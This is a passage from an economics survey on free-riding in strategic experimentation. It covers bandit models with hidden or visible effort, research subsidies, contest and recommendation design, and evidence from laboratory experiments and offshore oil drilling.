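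Suppose two co-authors give their project a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is, a breakthrough comes after 100 days of work on average and is worth 500 days of effort to each of them. They discount the future at r = 1/300 per day. At belief p, a day's work has an expected net benefit of 5p − 1 to the person who does it, so a lone author would give up when the belief falls to 0.2. The pair should continue until it falls to 0.1, because a breakthrough benefits them both.

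Each partner has to decide whether to do a day's work now or put it off. Putting it off for a day costs him 1/300 of the net benefit, 5p − 1. But if his partner is spending a share k of his time on the project, there is a chance kp/100 that the partner succeeds in the meantime and saves him the work. He is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

k = (5p − 1)/(3p).

When effort is visible, each partner's effort in the symmetric Markov equilibrium follows from the same kind of calculation as in the running example.

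| Belief | Share of time worked, effort hidden | Share of time worked, effort visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 27% |
| 0.40 | 83% | 14% |
| 0.30 | 56% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 1% |

The gap arises because a player who secretly shirks ends up with a different belief from his partner's. Suppose player 1 secretly takes the first ten days off. Player 2 thinks both have been working without success, so his belief falls to 0.452. Player 1 knows that only player 2 has worked, so his belief falls only to 0.476. Because he is more optimistic, player 1 has more reason to work and later makes up some of the lost time, while player 2 carries on as planned.

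If player 2 had seen player 1 shirk, player 2 would also have been more optimistic and would have worked harder in the following weeks, as in the symmetric equilibrium of the running example.

The partners still put off too much work. They work less and less as the belief falls towards 0.2, but never quite abandon the project. They take 82 days to reach a belief of 0.25, while two people working full time would take 55.

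Each partner expects a payoff worth 121 days of effort when effort is hidden and 81 when it is visible, compared with 71 if he worked alone and 132 under a planner. But visible effort would let the partners use threats. If they could hold each other to full-time work until the belief reached 0.2, each would expect 124. Hiding effort therefore helps partners a lot if they respond only to beliefs, but hurts them slightly if they can enforce an agreement.

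### Deadlines

Bonatti and Hörner show that a deadline can also make partners work harder. Just before the deadline, a partner can no longer put the work off, so he works as long as a day's work is worth the effort to him. He expects his partner to do the same.

If the co-authors must stop after 64 days, both work full time throughout. With a deadline of 100 days, they slow down as before, to about 30% of their time, and then work full time for the last 11 days.

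The 64-day deadline raises each partner's expected payoff by less than half a day's effort. They finish sooner, but they give up for good at a belief of 0.216, when they would otherwise have kept working a little. On day 64 both would want an extension, because another day's work would still be worth the effort. If they expect to get one, the deadline no longer gives them a reason to hurry.

### Bad news and small improvements

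Hiding effort has the opposite effect when the news is a breakdown. A player who shirks then slows the rise in the belief that the risky arm is good. If his partners see him shirk, they are less confident than they would have been and experiment less, which punishes him without anyone having to plan it. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe later work by Bonatti and Hörner in which players therefore experiment more when their actions are visible. When actions are hidden, there is only one equilibrium, in which each player waits for a random time before switching fully to the risky arm.

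Success can also discourage effort if it doesn't end the project. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2021) studies people who secretly work on improving a technology they share. Each improvement raises everyone's income from using the technology, so people give up more income when they spend time improving it further instead of using it. A small improvement can reduce effort so much that everyone ends up worse off. If people can discard their own small improvements after seeing their size, both effort and welfare increase.

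### Late or costly observation

Players may also see each other's results only after a delay, or only if they pay. In Gordon, Marlats and Ménager's version of the project model, each partner learns of the other's breakthrough after a fixed delay. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that effort in the symmetric equilibrium then cycles. The partners work full time for a while, stop, and start again, depending partly on whether news from the other's last spell of work could still arrive.

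In *Strategic observation with exponential bandits*, Marlats and Ménager (2021) study players who choose whether to observe one another. The running example shows why a fee for observing would affect when players look. Suppose two players experiment separately, and each can pay once to find out whether the other has had a success. Looking after 30 seconds would be useless, because both would keep using the risky arm whatever they found. A player who has had no success after 119 seconds is about to give up. There is then a 16% chance that the other has had one, and finding out is worth up to 292. A player who has to pay for each look would therefore do much of his experimenting without watching his partner, and look when he was close to stopping.

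## Payments, contracts and control of information

When beliefs are just above the efficient cutoff, a player loses by experimenting even though the group gains. An outsider who can move money between the players can make experimenting worthwhile for each of them, even if the players never punish one another.

Suppose a regulator pays each player τ for every second he spends on the risky arm. It raises the money through charges that don't depend on what the person paying them does. A player is then willing to experiment if b(p) + τ ≥ c(p), so the smallest payment that works is the opportunity cost minus the private benefit. If everyone follows the planner's rule, payments and charges cancel out and each player has the planner's value u(p). The planner's Bellman equation then gives b(p) = [u(p) − s + c(p)]/N, and the payment is

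τ(p) = c(p) − b(p) = [(N − 1)c(p) − (u(p) − s)]/N.

At the efficient cutoff, u(p) equals s and the payment is (N − 1)/N of the opportunity cost. For two players in the running example, the cutoff is 0.1639, the opportunity cost there is 5.90 and the payment is 2.95 per second, compared with a safe payoff of 10. At a belief of 0.3, a payment of 0.72 is enough, and above 0.337 the players need no payment. Larger groups need larger payments because each player gets a smaller share of the benefit he creates. At each group's efficient cutoff, the payment is 4.56 for three players and 7.90 for ten.

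The regulator can pay a flat 2.95 a second without tracking the belief. This is more than enough to keep a player experimenting when the belief is above the cutoff, and too little when it is below. Each player can fund his partner's payment, so the regulator needs no money of its own. If both experiment for the efficient 81 seconds, each pays and receives about 240. A player who shirks stops receiving the payment but still has to fund his partner's. The regulator has to see who is using the risky arm, and it has to know the payoffs, the success rate and the discount rate to calculate the payment. It must also make the charges compulsory, since a player who could opt out would still learn from the others.

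If the regulator can see successes but not who is experimenting, it can reward success instead. When one player succeeds, the other must pay him 15 per second for the rest of the game, which is everything the other player gains from learning that the arm is good. A success is then worth 3,600 to the player who has it, so he keeps experimenting until the belief falls to 0.1639. The other player gains nothing from that success, so he has no reason to wait for it.

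### Research subsidies

Besanko, Tong and Wu (2018), in *Subsidizing research programs with “if” and “when” uncertainty*, study a government that funds research without knowing the firms' starting belief about how promising a project is. The government can't even assign probabilities to what that belief might be. The firms race for a breakthrough, which earns the winner a prize, gives each of the other firms a smaller spillover payoff, and benefits consumers. The firms use Markov strategies, so they can't punish one another.

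Suppose two firms discount the future at 10% a year. Working full time costs each firm 20 a year and, if the project is viable, produces a breakthrough after two years on average. The winner earns 100, the other firm earns 40 and consumers gain 60. Without a subsidy, the firms give up when their belief that the project is viable falls to 0.4, because the winner's expected prize then only just covers the cost of the work. They also slow down before that, each hoping to collect 40 from the other's success. But a breakthrough is worth 200 in total, so they should work at full speed until the belief falls to 0.2.

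If raising public money has no cost beyond the transfer itself, Besanko and colleagues show that the government can achieve this with two instruments:

- An unrestricted grant, paid until someone succeeds, equal to r times the spillover payoff. Here that is 4 a year for each firm.
- A matching subsidy, which covers a fixed share of research costs. The share is (consumers' gain + N × spillover) / (consumers' gain + prize + (N − 1) × spillover), or 70% here.

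The grant removes a firm's reason to wait for its rival to succeed. The grant would be worth 40 if it lasted forever, so a firm whose rival succeeds gains 40 from the breakthrough but loses the same amount when the grant ends. The firm that succeeds also loses the grant, so its net gain is only 60, or 30% of the breakthrough's total value. With the matching subsidy, the firms also pay 30% of the cost, so they stop experimenting at the right belief.

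The grant alone would do harm. The firms wouldn't free-ride, but they would give up at a belief of 0.667, because success would end their grant. Money earmarked for a minimum level of research can also discourage a single firm from spending its own money, because it gives the firm a free chance of winning the prize. Besanko and colleagues therefore suggest that empirical studies distinguish between types of subsidy.

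The government has to observe research spending and commit to paying until there is a breakthrough. It doesn't need to know the firms' belief, because the same grant and matching rate work at every belief.

This stops being true when public funds are costly. Suppose that raising 100 in taxes costs society 125. Subsidizing firms that are certain the project is viable would waste money, because they would do the research anyway, but less confident firms need a subsidy, so no single policy is best in both cases. Besanko and colleagues therefore look for policies with the best worst-case result. This rules out grants and compulsory minimum spending, because the government might end up paying firms that have no faith in the project. It leaves matching subsidies of up to 44% in the example.

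The criterion doesn't determine which of these rates to choose, and it even allows a rate of zero. Besanko and colleagues favour the highest because it does the most to prevent underinvestment. With a 44% subsidy, the firms continue until the belief falls to 0.222, but they still free-ride by slowing down before then. If the government let them form a consortium and decide on research jointly, a 26% subsidy would keep them at full speed until the belief fell to 0.213. Hörner and colleagues point out that firms that respond to each other's past actions could also do better than the Markov equilibrium here. When public funds have no extra cost, the subsidy alone eliminates free-riding.

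### Bonuses when effort is hidden

A funder who can't tell whether a researcher is working has to pay for results, and the bonus must allow for what the researcher learns. Suppose a researcher has two months for a project that has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, each month of work has a 50% chance of success. Working for a month costs him 1.

After a failure in the first month, his belief is 1/3 and his chance of success in the second month is 1/6, so he needs a bonus of 6 to continue. In the first month his chance is 1/4 and a bonus of 4 would cover his effort, but the employer has to offer 6 then too, because he could gain by secretly taking the month off. He would start the second month with a belief of 1/2 while his employer thought it was 1/3, and the bonus of 6 would give him an expected profit of 0.5.

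The researcher therefore expects to earn 0.5 more than the cost of his effort. An employer who knows this can charge him 0.5 at the start, and the plan remains efficient. Setting the charge is harder if the employer doesn't know the researcher's ability. In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) study hidden effort, private learning and hidden ability together, and find that generally only their combination rules out efficiency.

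A more able researcher is more likely to succeed at a given belief about whether the project is feasible, but failure is also more discouraging for him. If a month of his work succeeds 80% of the time on a feasible project, his chance of success in the first month is 40%, compared with 25% for a less able researcher. After a failure, his chance in the second month is only 13%, compared with 17% for the less able one. The more able researcher should therefore sometimes work longer than the less able one and sometimes stop sooner.

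The employer must be able to verify a success and to commit at the start to the whole schedule of bonuses. *Learning from Failures* (2020) finds that even under the best contract, the employer may pay for more experimenting than is efficient, because this reduces what the researcher earns from his private information. The best payment can also be hard to compute. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) develops an algorithm for choosing a subsidy when an agent decides after each result whether to continue. The algorithm relies on the agent's expected payoff changing linearly with the subsidy for any fixed plan of experiments.

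### When a contest should share the prize

A funder can offer several researchers a single prize and let them compete for it. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) study how to design a contest with a fixed prize to maximize the probability of at least one success. The contestants' effort is hidden, and nobody knows at first whether success is feasible.

Halac and colleagues show that a hidden contest with equal sharing can be better than a public race. In the hidden contest, nobody learns of the others' successes until the deadline, when everyone who has succeeded gets an equal share of the prize. The public race gives the whole prize to the first person who succeeds and announces the success at once. It is the obvious design because sharing the prize seems to reduce the reward, and secrecy means that people may work for a prize that is already gone. It is also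 better than any contest that changes only one of these features.

Suppose two contestants think there is a 50% chance that the task is feasible. If it is, each succeeds after 100 days of work on average. The prize is worth 400 days of effort, and they don't discount the future. In the public race, each knows that the other has failed too, so their belief falls quickly. They stop after 55 days, when their belief reaches 25% and another day's work has an expected reward of 0.25 × 400/100 = 1 day of effort.

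In the hidden contest, a contestant knows only about his own failures, and after 69 days he believes there is a 1/3 chance that the task is feasible. If it is, there is a 50% chance that his rival has already succeeded, so his expected share is worth 300. Another day's work is again worth 1/3 × 300/100 = 1, but he has worked two weeks longer.

| Contest | Days worked by each without success | Chance of at least one success if the task is feasible |
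|---|---|---|
| Public, winner takes all | 55 | 67% |
| Hidden, winner takes all | 45 | 59% |
| Hidden, equal shares | 69 | 75% |

For two contestants who don't discount, hidden sharing is better exactly when the public race would end at a belief below 0.5. In that case, bad news about the rival discourages effort more than a smaller expected prize does. If the contestants start with a belief of 0.9 and the prize is worth only 125 days of effort, the public race ends at a belief of 0.8 and has a 56% chance of success on a feasible task, compared with 33% for hidden sharing.

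The funder has to verify successes, commit to keeping them secret and stop the contestants from revealing them. A contestant who has succeeded would like his rival to know, because the rival would otherwise take half the prize but might give up, as in the public race, if he thought he had lost. In the example, however, an announcement would also prove that the task is feasible, so the rival would work harder for his half.

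The hidden contest also wastes effort. In the example, if the task is feasible, both contestants have a 25% chance of succeeding together, although the funder needs only one success. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) notes that Halac and colleagues look for the contest most likely to produce a breakthrough, which may not be the socially efficient one.

A designer can limit the waste by revealing at intervals whether anyone has succeeded. Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues find in *Optimal Feedback in Contests* that the best contest in a related model runs in cycles of fixed length. If anyone has succeeded by the end of a cycle, all who succeeded share the prize equally. Otherwise the designer announces that nobody has succeeded, and a new cycle begins.

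### Recommendations instead of payments

Payments may not be practical when the experimenters are millions of people choosing films or routes, because a website can pay someone to play a film but can't easily check that they watched it. But the website controls what each person knows about other people's experiences.

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, study people who arrive one at a time and each choose once between two actions. Each action always gives the same payoff, but nobody knows it until someone tries the action. A planner sees every choice and payoff and recommends an action to each new arrival. People follow the recommendation only if it is in their own interest, which gives the *obedience constraint*:

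E[payoff of the recommended action | recommendation] ≥ E[payoff of the other action | recommendation].

Suppose drivers choose between route A, whose payoff is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 10, and route B, whose payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The first driver takes A, which has the higher average payoff (6 against 5). If a navigation app published his payoff, the second driver would try B only if A had paid less than 5. If A had paid 5 or more, every later driver would take A too, even if B was better.

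Now suppose the app keeps the result secret and recommends B to the second driver whenever A's payoff was less than x. He knows this rule, so when the app recommends B, he infers that A's expected payoff is (2 + x)/2. He follows the recommendation if this is no more than 5, so x can be as high as 8. When A's payoff was between 5 and 8, he would have preferred A had he known the result, but he can't tell these cases from the ones in which B has the higher expected payoff.

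The app can get B tested in more cases with the third driver. It recommends B to him if the second driver found it better than A, or if A's payoff was above 8 and nobody has tried B. The first case raises his expected payoff by 1.05 and the second lowers it by 1.00, so he follows the recommendation. The app can therefore have B tested by the third driver at the latest, whatever A's payoff, if enough drivers are still to come to make the test worthwhile.

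Kremer and colleagues show that the best policy always has this form, with a rising series of thresholds for successive arrivals. The number of people who take the worse action for the sake of others stays below a fixed limit, however many arrive. The average payoff therefore approaches what a planner could achieve by giving orders. If the planner has some money, Kremer and colleagues recommend spending all of it to persuade the second person. They also report that the president of Waze, the navigation company, admitted that it sent drivers down some routes because it had no information about those routes.

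### Building up credibility

*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) applies the idea to a product whose quality becomes known gradually. Each user gets a payoff of 1 from a good product and 0 from a bad one, and the user's time is otherwise worth s. Users arrive continuously and decide once whether to try the product. They initially believe it is good with probability p0, which is below s, so nobody would try it without a recommendation. The designer sometimes receives conclusive evidence that the product is good, either from its own research or from users.

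Let g be the probability that good news has arrived and p the designer's belief if it hasn't. The designer recommends the product to everyone after good news and to a share α of users otherwise. The obedience constraint is then

[g + (1 − g)αp] / [g + (1 − g)α] ≥ s.

The left side is the belief of a user who receives a recommendation. Suppose s = 0.5, p0 = 0.4, and the designer's research has a 10% chance of identifying a good film before its release. Then g is 0.04 and p is 0.375. If the research produces no good news, the designer can still recommend the film to one user in six, and a user who receives a recommendation has a belief of 0.5.

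As time passes, users think it more likely that good news has arrived, so the designer can recommend the product to more of them without it. The largest share is

α = (1 − s)(p0 − p) / [(1 − p0)(s − p)].

With the same values of s and p0, this share is zero at the start, 14% when the designer's belief has fallen to 0.38 and 42% when it has fallen to 0.3. The designer stops these recommendations at the same belief at which a planner who could order people to try the product would stop. Users therefore experiment as much in total as they would under the planner, but more slowly. If the designer gets news only from its users, experimentation never starts, because users would have no reason to believe a recommendation.

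The designer needs to see users' results and keep them private. It must also avoid recommending the product too often, since users would then ignore its recommendations. Che and Hörner suggest that a limit on the number of recommendations can make this restraint believable. The music service Pandora, for example, had experts classify each song by hand, which took about 20 minutes a song. If everyone can see the recommendations, the designer can't privately recommend the product to a few users and has to start a public campaign at a random time instead. In an earlier version, *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (2015), they find that full transparency may be best if the designer can't observe each user's cost of trying the product.

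### When people can wait

The users in these two models can't free-ride, because each has only one chance to choose. *Optimal Feedback Dynamics Against Free-Riding in Collective Experimentation* (Chen, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which people can wait for news. Its example is a government introducing a vaccine. Serious side effects occur only if the vaccine is bad, and reports of them become more likely as more people take it. Only the government sees these reports.

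Suppose there are two periods and a 50% chance that the vaccine is good. Half the citizens value it at 0.6 and the other half at 0.4, and a bad vaccine does harm of 1 to anyone who takes it. Citizens don't discount the future. If the first group takes a bad vaccine in period 1, there is a 50% chance of bad news.

A citizen in the first group expects a payoff of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 from taking the vaccine at once. If the others in his group take it and the government publishes what it learns, he can wait and take it only if there is no bad news. Waiting is then worth 0.2, so he waits, and so does everyone else. If the government publishes nothing, the first group has no reason to wait, but the second group never takes the vaccine.

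The best policy lies between these two. The government always advises against the vaccine after bad news, and half the time when there has been no bad news. This halves the value of waiting to 0.1, so the first group is willing to go ahead. When the government recommends the vaccine, the chance that it is bad has fallen to 1/3, which is low enough for the second group to take it. The average payoff per citizen is 0.0625, compared with 0.05 under full disclosure. If the government could order the first group to take the vaccine and then publish everything, the average would be 0.075.

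Chen and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind is also best with many periods and a continuous range of valuations. The government needs only two messages, and once it has advised against the vaccine, it never withdraws that advice. It therefore has to commit to warning against a vaccine that may well be safe, and to keeping the warning in place even if no bad news ever comes. A government that cared about its citizens would be tempted to reverse the warning, and if people expected this, waiting would become attractive again.

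Chen and colleagues contrast their result with two other recent papers on people who can wait. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) consider only the timing of announcements and find it best to publish bad news at once and delay good news. The users in their model differ in patience rather than in how much they value the product. Lyu and Liao (2025) study people with identical preferences who arrive one after another.

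## Evidence from the laboratory and from industry

Subsidies, contests and secrecy are worth using only if people would otherwise free-ride. Hoelzemann and Klein tested whether they do in Sydney in 2017, with 100 people who played the running example on computers in 20 pairs and 20 trios. Players could switch arms at any moment, and their screens showed what everyone in the group was doing and earning. The screens did not show the current belief, so players had to judge for themselves how much a run of failures should discourage them.

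In half the groups, everyone had the same risky arm, as in the theory. In the other half, the quality of each player's arm was independent of the quality of the other players' arms, so players could watch their partners but had nothing to learn from them. Each group played six games. Hoelzemann and Klein drew the length of each game, the quality of the arms and the timing of successes in advance, and used the same draws for both kinds of group, so neither kind could have better luck.

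### What a shared arm should change

A player with an independent arm should act like a lone player and stop experimenting for good when his belief falls to 0.2326. In the best equilibrium with a shared arm, players use the same cutoff but reach it sooner. They switch arms at most once, all at the same time, so nobody experiments alone.

Players in this experiment could not divide their time between the arms, so the only possible Markov equilibria are those where they take turns. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that in every one of these, at least one player is on the safe arm whenever the belief is in the free-riding range, between 0.2326 and 0.343 (0.361 for trios). In these equilibria, a pioneer also experiments alone for part of the time, and at least one player returns to the risky arm after leaving it.

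### What the players did

| | Pairs, shared arm | Pairs, independent arms | Trios, shared arm | Trios, independent arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the risky arm in the free-riding range | 0.505 | 0.776 | 0.510 | 0.779 |
| Players who used a cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one player experimenting | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Changes of arm per player in each game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
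| Average payoff | 1,235.50 | 1,030.75 | 1,420.28 | 981.22 |

The figures on behaviour cover the time before a success or the end of the game. A player counts as using a cutoff if he starts on the risky arm and never returns to it after leaving. The differences in behaviour are all very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001 for each). The evidence for differences in payoffs is weaker, especially for pairs (p = 0.067, compared with 0.010 for trios).

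In a two-player Markov equilibrium, exactly one player experiments in the free-riding range, so the average share of time on the risky arm should be one half. The pairs came close to that, but so would two players who each chose by tossing a coin. However, exactly one player experimented 63% of the time, and this would happen at most half of the time if both players experimented independently with equal probability. One player in a pair therefore tended to play safe while the other experimented.

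The players also paid more attention to their partner's results when they could learn from them. Eye tracking showed that 39% of glances at the payoff displays went to the partner's results in pairs with a shared arm, compared with 14% when the arms were independent. The players seem to have used this information, since they earned more on average with a shared arm.

But that average is based on only six sets of random draws. In one game reported in Hoelzemann and Klein's (2021) *Supplement to “Bandits in the lab”*, pairs with a shared arm earned 818 and pairs with independent arms earned 1,177. Another game ended after 32 seconds, and in a third a player had a success after 9 seconds of experimenting. Only four games provide any evidence about the free-riding range.

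### Too little at high beliefs, too much at low ones

A player should use the risky arm, whatever his partners do, at beliefs above 0.358 in a pair and 0.374 in a trio. In this range, pairs with a shared arm used it only 67.5% of the time, compared with 89.9% for pairs with independent arms. Trios used it 63.2% of the time with a shared arm and 93.2% with independent arms.

Sharing an arm reduced experimenting even where free-riding makes no sense, which complicates the free-riding explanation. For trios, the reduction was 30 percentage points in that range and 27 points in the range where free-riding does make sense. For pairs, the reductions were 22 and 27 points. Hoelzemann and Klein tested whether the reduction was larger in the range where free-riding makes sense, and found that it was for pairs (p = 0.039) but not for trios (p = 0.51).

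They suggest that the players meant to free-ride but misjudged when to start. In pairs with a shared arm, the first switch to the safe arm came after about 18 seconds on average. If both players had experimented until then, the belief would have been about 0.41, and the risky arm would still have paid slightly more than the safe one. It is hard to call switching at that point free-riding in the theory's sense, because the player gave up current income as well as information.

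The opposite happened once the belief had fallen below 0.2326. Players with independent arms should then have stopped using the risky arm, but in the two games that lasted long enough, they used it 66% to 76% of the time. Players with a shared arm used it 33% to 51% of the time. Players experimented less as failures mounted, but the decline was much less sharp than the theory predicts. These games also showed no sign of an encouragement effect, which the theory doesn't predict when one success is conclusive.

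### Did the players use Markov strategies?

The results are strong evidence against the best equilibrium. If we leave out the very short game and the one with the early success, players with a shared arm used a cutoff in 5 of 80 cases in pairs and 23 of 120 in trios. Players with independent arms used one in 63 of 80 cases in pairs and 88 of 120 in trios, so players had no general difficulty with cutoffs.

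It is much less clear that the players were using Markov strategies. Hoelzemann and Klein say only that the behaviour fits the qualitative features of those equilibria, and they don't regard this as conclusive. A player who does his share and then expects his partner to take a turn would produce the same lone pioneers and frequent switches, but his strategy isn't Markov because it depends on who has already experimented. Averages by belief can't separate the two explanations. To do that, we would need to compare players who hold the same belief according to whether their partner has just experimented or just shirked.

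Payoffs can't settle the matter either. Expected payoffs in the best equilibrium and under turn-taking differ by only 10 to 15, while the observed payoffs had a standard deviation of more than 1,000, so an experiment would need hundreds of thousands of games to detect the gap between pairs. With the six sets of draws that Hoelzemann and Klein used, pairs in the best equilibrium would have earned at least as much as efficient pairs in every game, because giving up early never happened to be a mistake.

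At the experiment's exchange rate, the gap was worth only 10 to 15 Australian cents to the players, and they were paid for only one of their six games, so those who liked taking turns gave up almost nothing by doing so. I therefore read the experiment as strong evidence that players don't settle on the best equilibrium when it earns them little more, but as weak evidence about what they would do if threats were worth much more.

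### Smaller and later experiments

In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) avoided many of these difficulties by cutting the game to two periods. Their 52 participants each played 20 rounds. The risky option was three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, and it paid $5 for each red ball drawn. Both players saw the results before they chose again. If every share is equally likely, the three draws are worth $7.50 on average. The safe option paid $4, $8 or $12 depending on the player, and each player also knew how much it paid their partner.

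The best choice for a player with a safe payoff of $8 depends on his partner's safe payoff. A partner with a safe payoff of $12 has no reason to experiment, so the $8 player can learn only by experimenting himself. This costs him $0.50 and raises the payoff from his second choice by $1.25 on average, so he should experiment. A partner with a safe payoff of $4 will take the risky option anyway. The $8 player's own draws would then add only $0.14 to the value of what he learns, so he should play safe and watch his partner.

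The $8 players experimented 47% of the time with a $12 partner and 22% of the time with a $4 partner. They responded to the chance of free information, but more than half the time they failed to experiment when nobody else would. Boyce and colleagues conclude that people undervalue information. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that some players may instead have avoided the urn because they disliked unknown odds, since nobody told them how likely each share of red balls was.

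A later experiment, reported in Brütt (2025), *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, gave a more hopeful result. Members of two-person teams chose how much effort to put into a project in each of two stages, and a breakthrough paid both members. Teams differed in whether teammates could see each other's effort and whether they worked on one project or had one each.

Brütt found that team members worked harder when they could see each other's effort, and harder on a joint project than on separate ones. The teams largely overcame free-riding. In theory, visible effort on a joint project should instead lead to less work, as it does for the two co-authors under Markov strategies.

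Threats don't appear to explain this. Apart from its effect on beliefs, a member's early effort made no difference to what his partner did later. Brütt argues that people lead by example and create a norm of hard work. This may not carry over to a shared risky arm, because a breakthrough in these teams paid the partner directly, which gave anyone who cared about his partner an extra reason to work. The second stage was also the last, so a member had no future cooperation to gain by punishing a shirker.

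Brütt also reports a 2020 experiment by Kwon, in which groups kept experimenting at lower beliefs than the theory predicts and so produced more information than individuals did. That fits how Hoelzemann and Klein's players behaved at low beliefs, though it could equally reflect cooperation or a reluctance to give up.

Dividers kept the players in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment from talking, and they could punish a partner only by ceasing to experiment. Communication may matter a good deal. In a study of an ordinary public good by Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014), which Hoelzemann and Klein cite, people contributed more when they could adjust continuously rather than at fixed intervals, but only if they could also communicate freely. If players in an experimentation game behave the same way, being able to respond quickly to a free-rider may achieve little until they have agreed on what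 to do.

### Waiting for a neighbour's well in the Gulf of Mexico

Oil firms have far more at stake than students in an experiment. In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (1996), Hendricks and Porter studied 2,255 leases off Texas and Louisiana that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979. A firm had five years to start drilling or lose the lease. An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only half of the explored leases produced oil or gas worth extracting, so firms had good reason to wait for a neighbour's results.

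They model the wait as a war of attrition between two firms with a lease each. Let V be what a firm expects to gain by drilling now, W what it expects if its neighbour drills first, and q the chance that the neighbour drills this quarter. The firm is indifferent between drilling and waiting when

V = δ[qW + (1 − q)V], which gives q = (1 − δ)V / [δ(W − V)].

Drilling was worth about $3.65 million on average. Seeing the neighbour's result first saves the cost of a well about half the time, so W − V is about $0.75 million. With a discount rate of 1% a quarter, q is about 5%. Each firm is then so slow to drill that there is a 15% chance neither has started before the last quarter, when both drill at once because they have nothing left to wait for.

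Firms showed the same rush to drill before the deadline. In areas where they had bought more than 20 leases at one sale, they drilled 32% of the leases in the first year. They drilled 15% of the remaining undrilled leases in the third year and 30% in the fifth. They never drilled 24% of all the leases, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million for each of these. If neighbours had coordinated, they would have drilled one well, looked at the result and finished long before the deadline. Hendricks and Porter see signs of such coordination only in very small areas, with about three leases on average.

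A single owner might also hold back until the deadline if he hoped for higher prices, but oil and gas prices hardly moved during most of this period. Private information is harder to rule out, because a firm with discouraging seismic data may wait as long as one that wants to learn from its neighbour. Firms also responded more consistently to the number of wells their neighbours drilled than to the number that succeeded, as if the decision to drill itself revealed what a neighbour knew.

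Hendricks and Porter did not estimate how much the delay cost. With N firms in an area, their game can have 2^N − N − 1 equilibria in which some firms randomise (1,013 for ten firms), and they did not trust any rule for choosing among them.

These leases also provide little evidence about threats to stop experimenting, because a firm with one lease has no more wells to withhold once it has drilled. Firms could have signed agreements in advance, but Hendricks and Porter think this was difficult because the firms read the seismic data differently and feared giving away their expertise before the next auction.

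Firms on neighbouring leases may also draw oil from the same pool. Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, considers both this effect and the information effect in the Gulf of Mexico. A firm has a reason to wait for information from its neighbour's well, but also a reason to drill before that well drains a shared pool. If the two effects roughly cancel out, firms may drill at an ordinary pace even though both effects are distorting their decisions.

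### The cost of waiting in the North Sea

Charles Hodgson estimates the loss from free-riding in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (2024). The data show where every exploration well was drilled in the main British oil region from 1964 to 1990 and whether it found oil. British rules divide the profits from a field that crosses a boundary, which removes most of the incentive to drain a neighbour's oil.

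Hodgson first estimates how much a well reveals about its surroundings. Success on one block, an area of about 22 by 18 kilometres, raises a firm's estimate of the chance of success on the next two blocks but reveals almost nothing about those farther away. Hodgson then models each firm as deciding every month whether to drill, given what it knows and how often it expects its rivals to drill.

The results of a well stayed confidential for about five years, but firms could sell them, and employees or shared investors could leak them. Hodgson infers how much firms learned early by comparing a firm's response to its rivals' wells with its response to its own. The firms behaved as if they saw 64% of their rivals' results before publication. This figure combines leaks, sales and good guesses, which can't be separated using the data.

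The model can then simulate what firms would have done under other conditions. Surplus here means revenue minus the costs of exploration and development, in billions of 2015 dollars.

| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus, undiscounted | Surplus, discounted to 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 1,554 | 34 | 42.4 | 5.35 |
| No incentive to free-ride | 1,675 | 56 | 64.5 | 9.27 |
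| All results visible, firms' drilling rules unchanged | 1,574 | 39 | 52.3 | 6.96 |
| All results visible, firms adjust | 1,557 | 37 | 39.8 | 4.72 |
| Firms share results and maximise joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 81.6 | 13.02 |

Without the incentive to free-ride, firms explore about a year and a half earlier and the surplus rises by 52%, or 73% when discounted. They drill only 8% more wells but develop two thirds more blocks, because they find the oil sooner and are quicker to develop it. Part of this gain may come from the simulation's end date, because a field that free-riding delays from 1989 to 1991 is counted as lost, not just late.

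Hodgson's simulation removes the incentive to free-ride by having each firm believe that its rivals will never drill again and that their past results will stay secret, even though the firm keeps learning from them as before. No government could reproduce this exactly, and the remedies available to a regulator have smaller effects.

One option is to change how long well results stay confidential. Publishing them at once makes firms drill about 2.5% fewer wells but develop 11.6% more blocks per well. Hodgson finds that this would raise the discounted surplus by 28%, to 6.85, and that a confidentiality period of seven and a half years would also be better than the actual five. In the North Sea, secrecy can lead a firm to drill where a rival already knows there is no oil. This problem doesn't arise with a shared risky arm, where a second player's experiment always adds evidence.

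An apparent conflict between two simulations weakens the case for immediate publication. One puts the surplus from a confidentiality period of zero well above the surplus under the actual rules. In the other, shown in the table, the discounted surplus falls to 4.72, below its level under the actual rules, when firms see all results and adjust their drilling, which seems to describe the same situation.

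Another remedy is to give each firm licences that lie close together, so that it keeps more of the information from its own wells. In Hodgson's simulation, this raises discounted surplus by 4%, but the working paper prints identical results for another simulation, in which firms expect constant oil prices, so one set may be a misprint. The idea has some support in the drilling records, since firms were more likely to explore a block when they held more of the blocks around it.

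Firms could in principle solve the problem by selling each other their results. Hendricks and Kovenock found that bargaining over the information can correct underinvestment if its ownership is clear, but that firms would still drill too much in promising areas because they have an incentive to hide what they know. Hodgson adds that a firm may be reluctant to sell its results because they could help it win its next licence.

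The North Sea estimates also can't show whether firms respond to one another's past conduct. In Hodgson's model, a firm's decisions depend on its beliefs, the licences, the oil price and the wells whose results it hasn't seen, but it never holds back to punish a rival for shirking. If real firms drilled early because they feared such punishment, the model would explain this by something else, such as low drilling costs. The estimates therefore show how much firms lose if they don't use threats.
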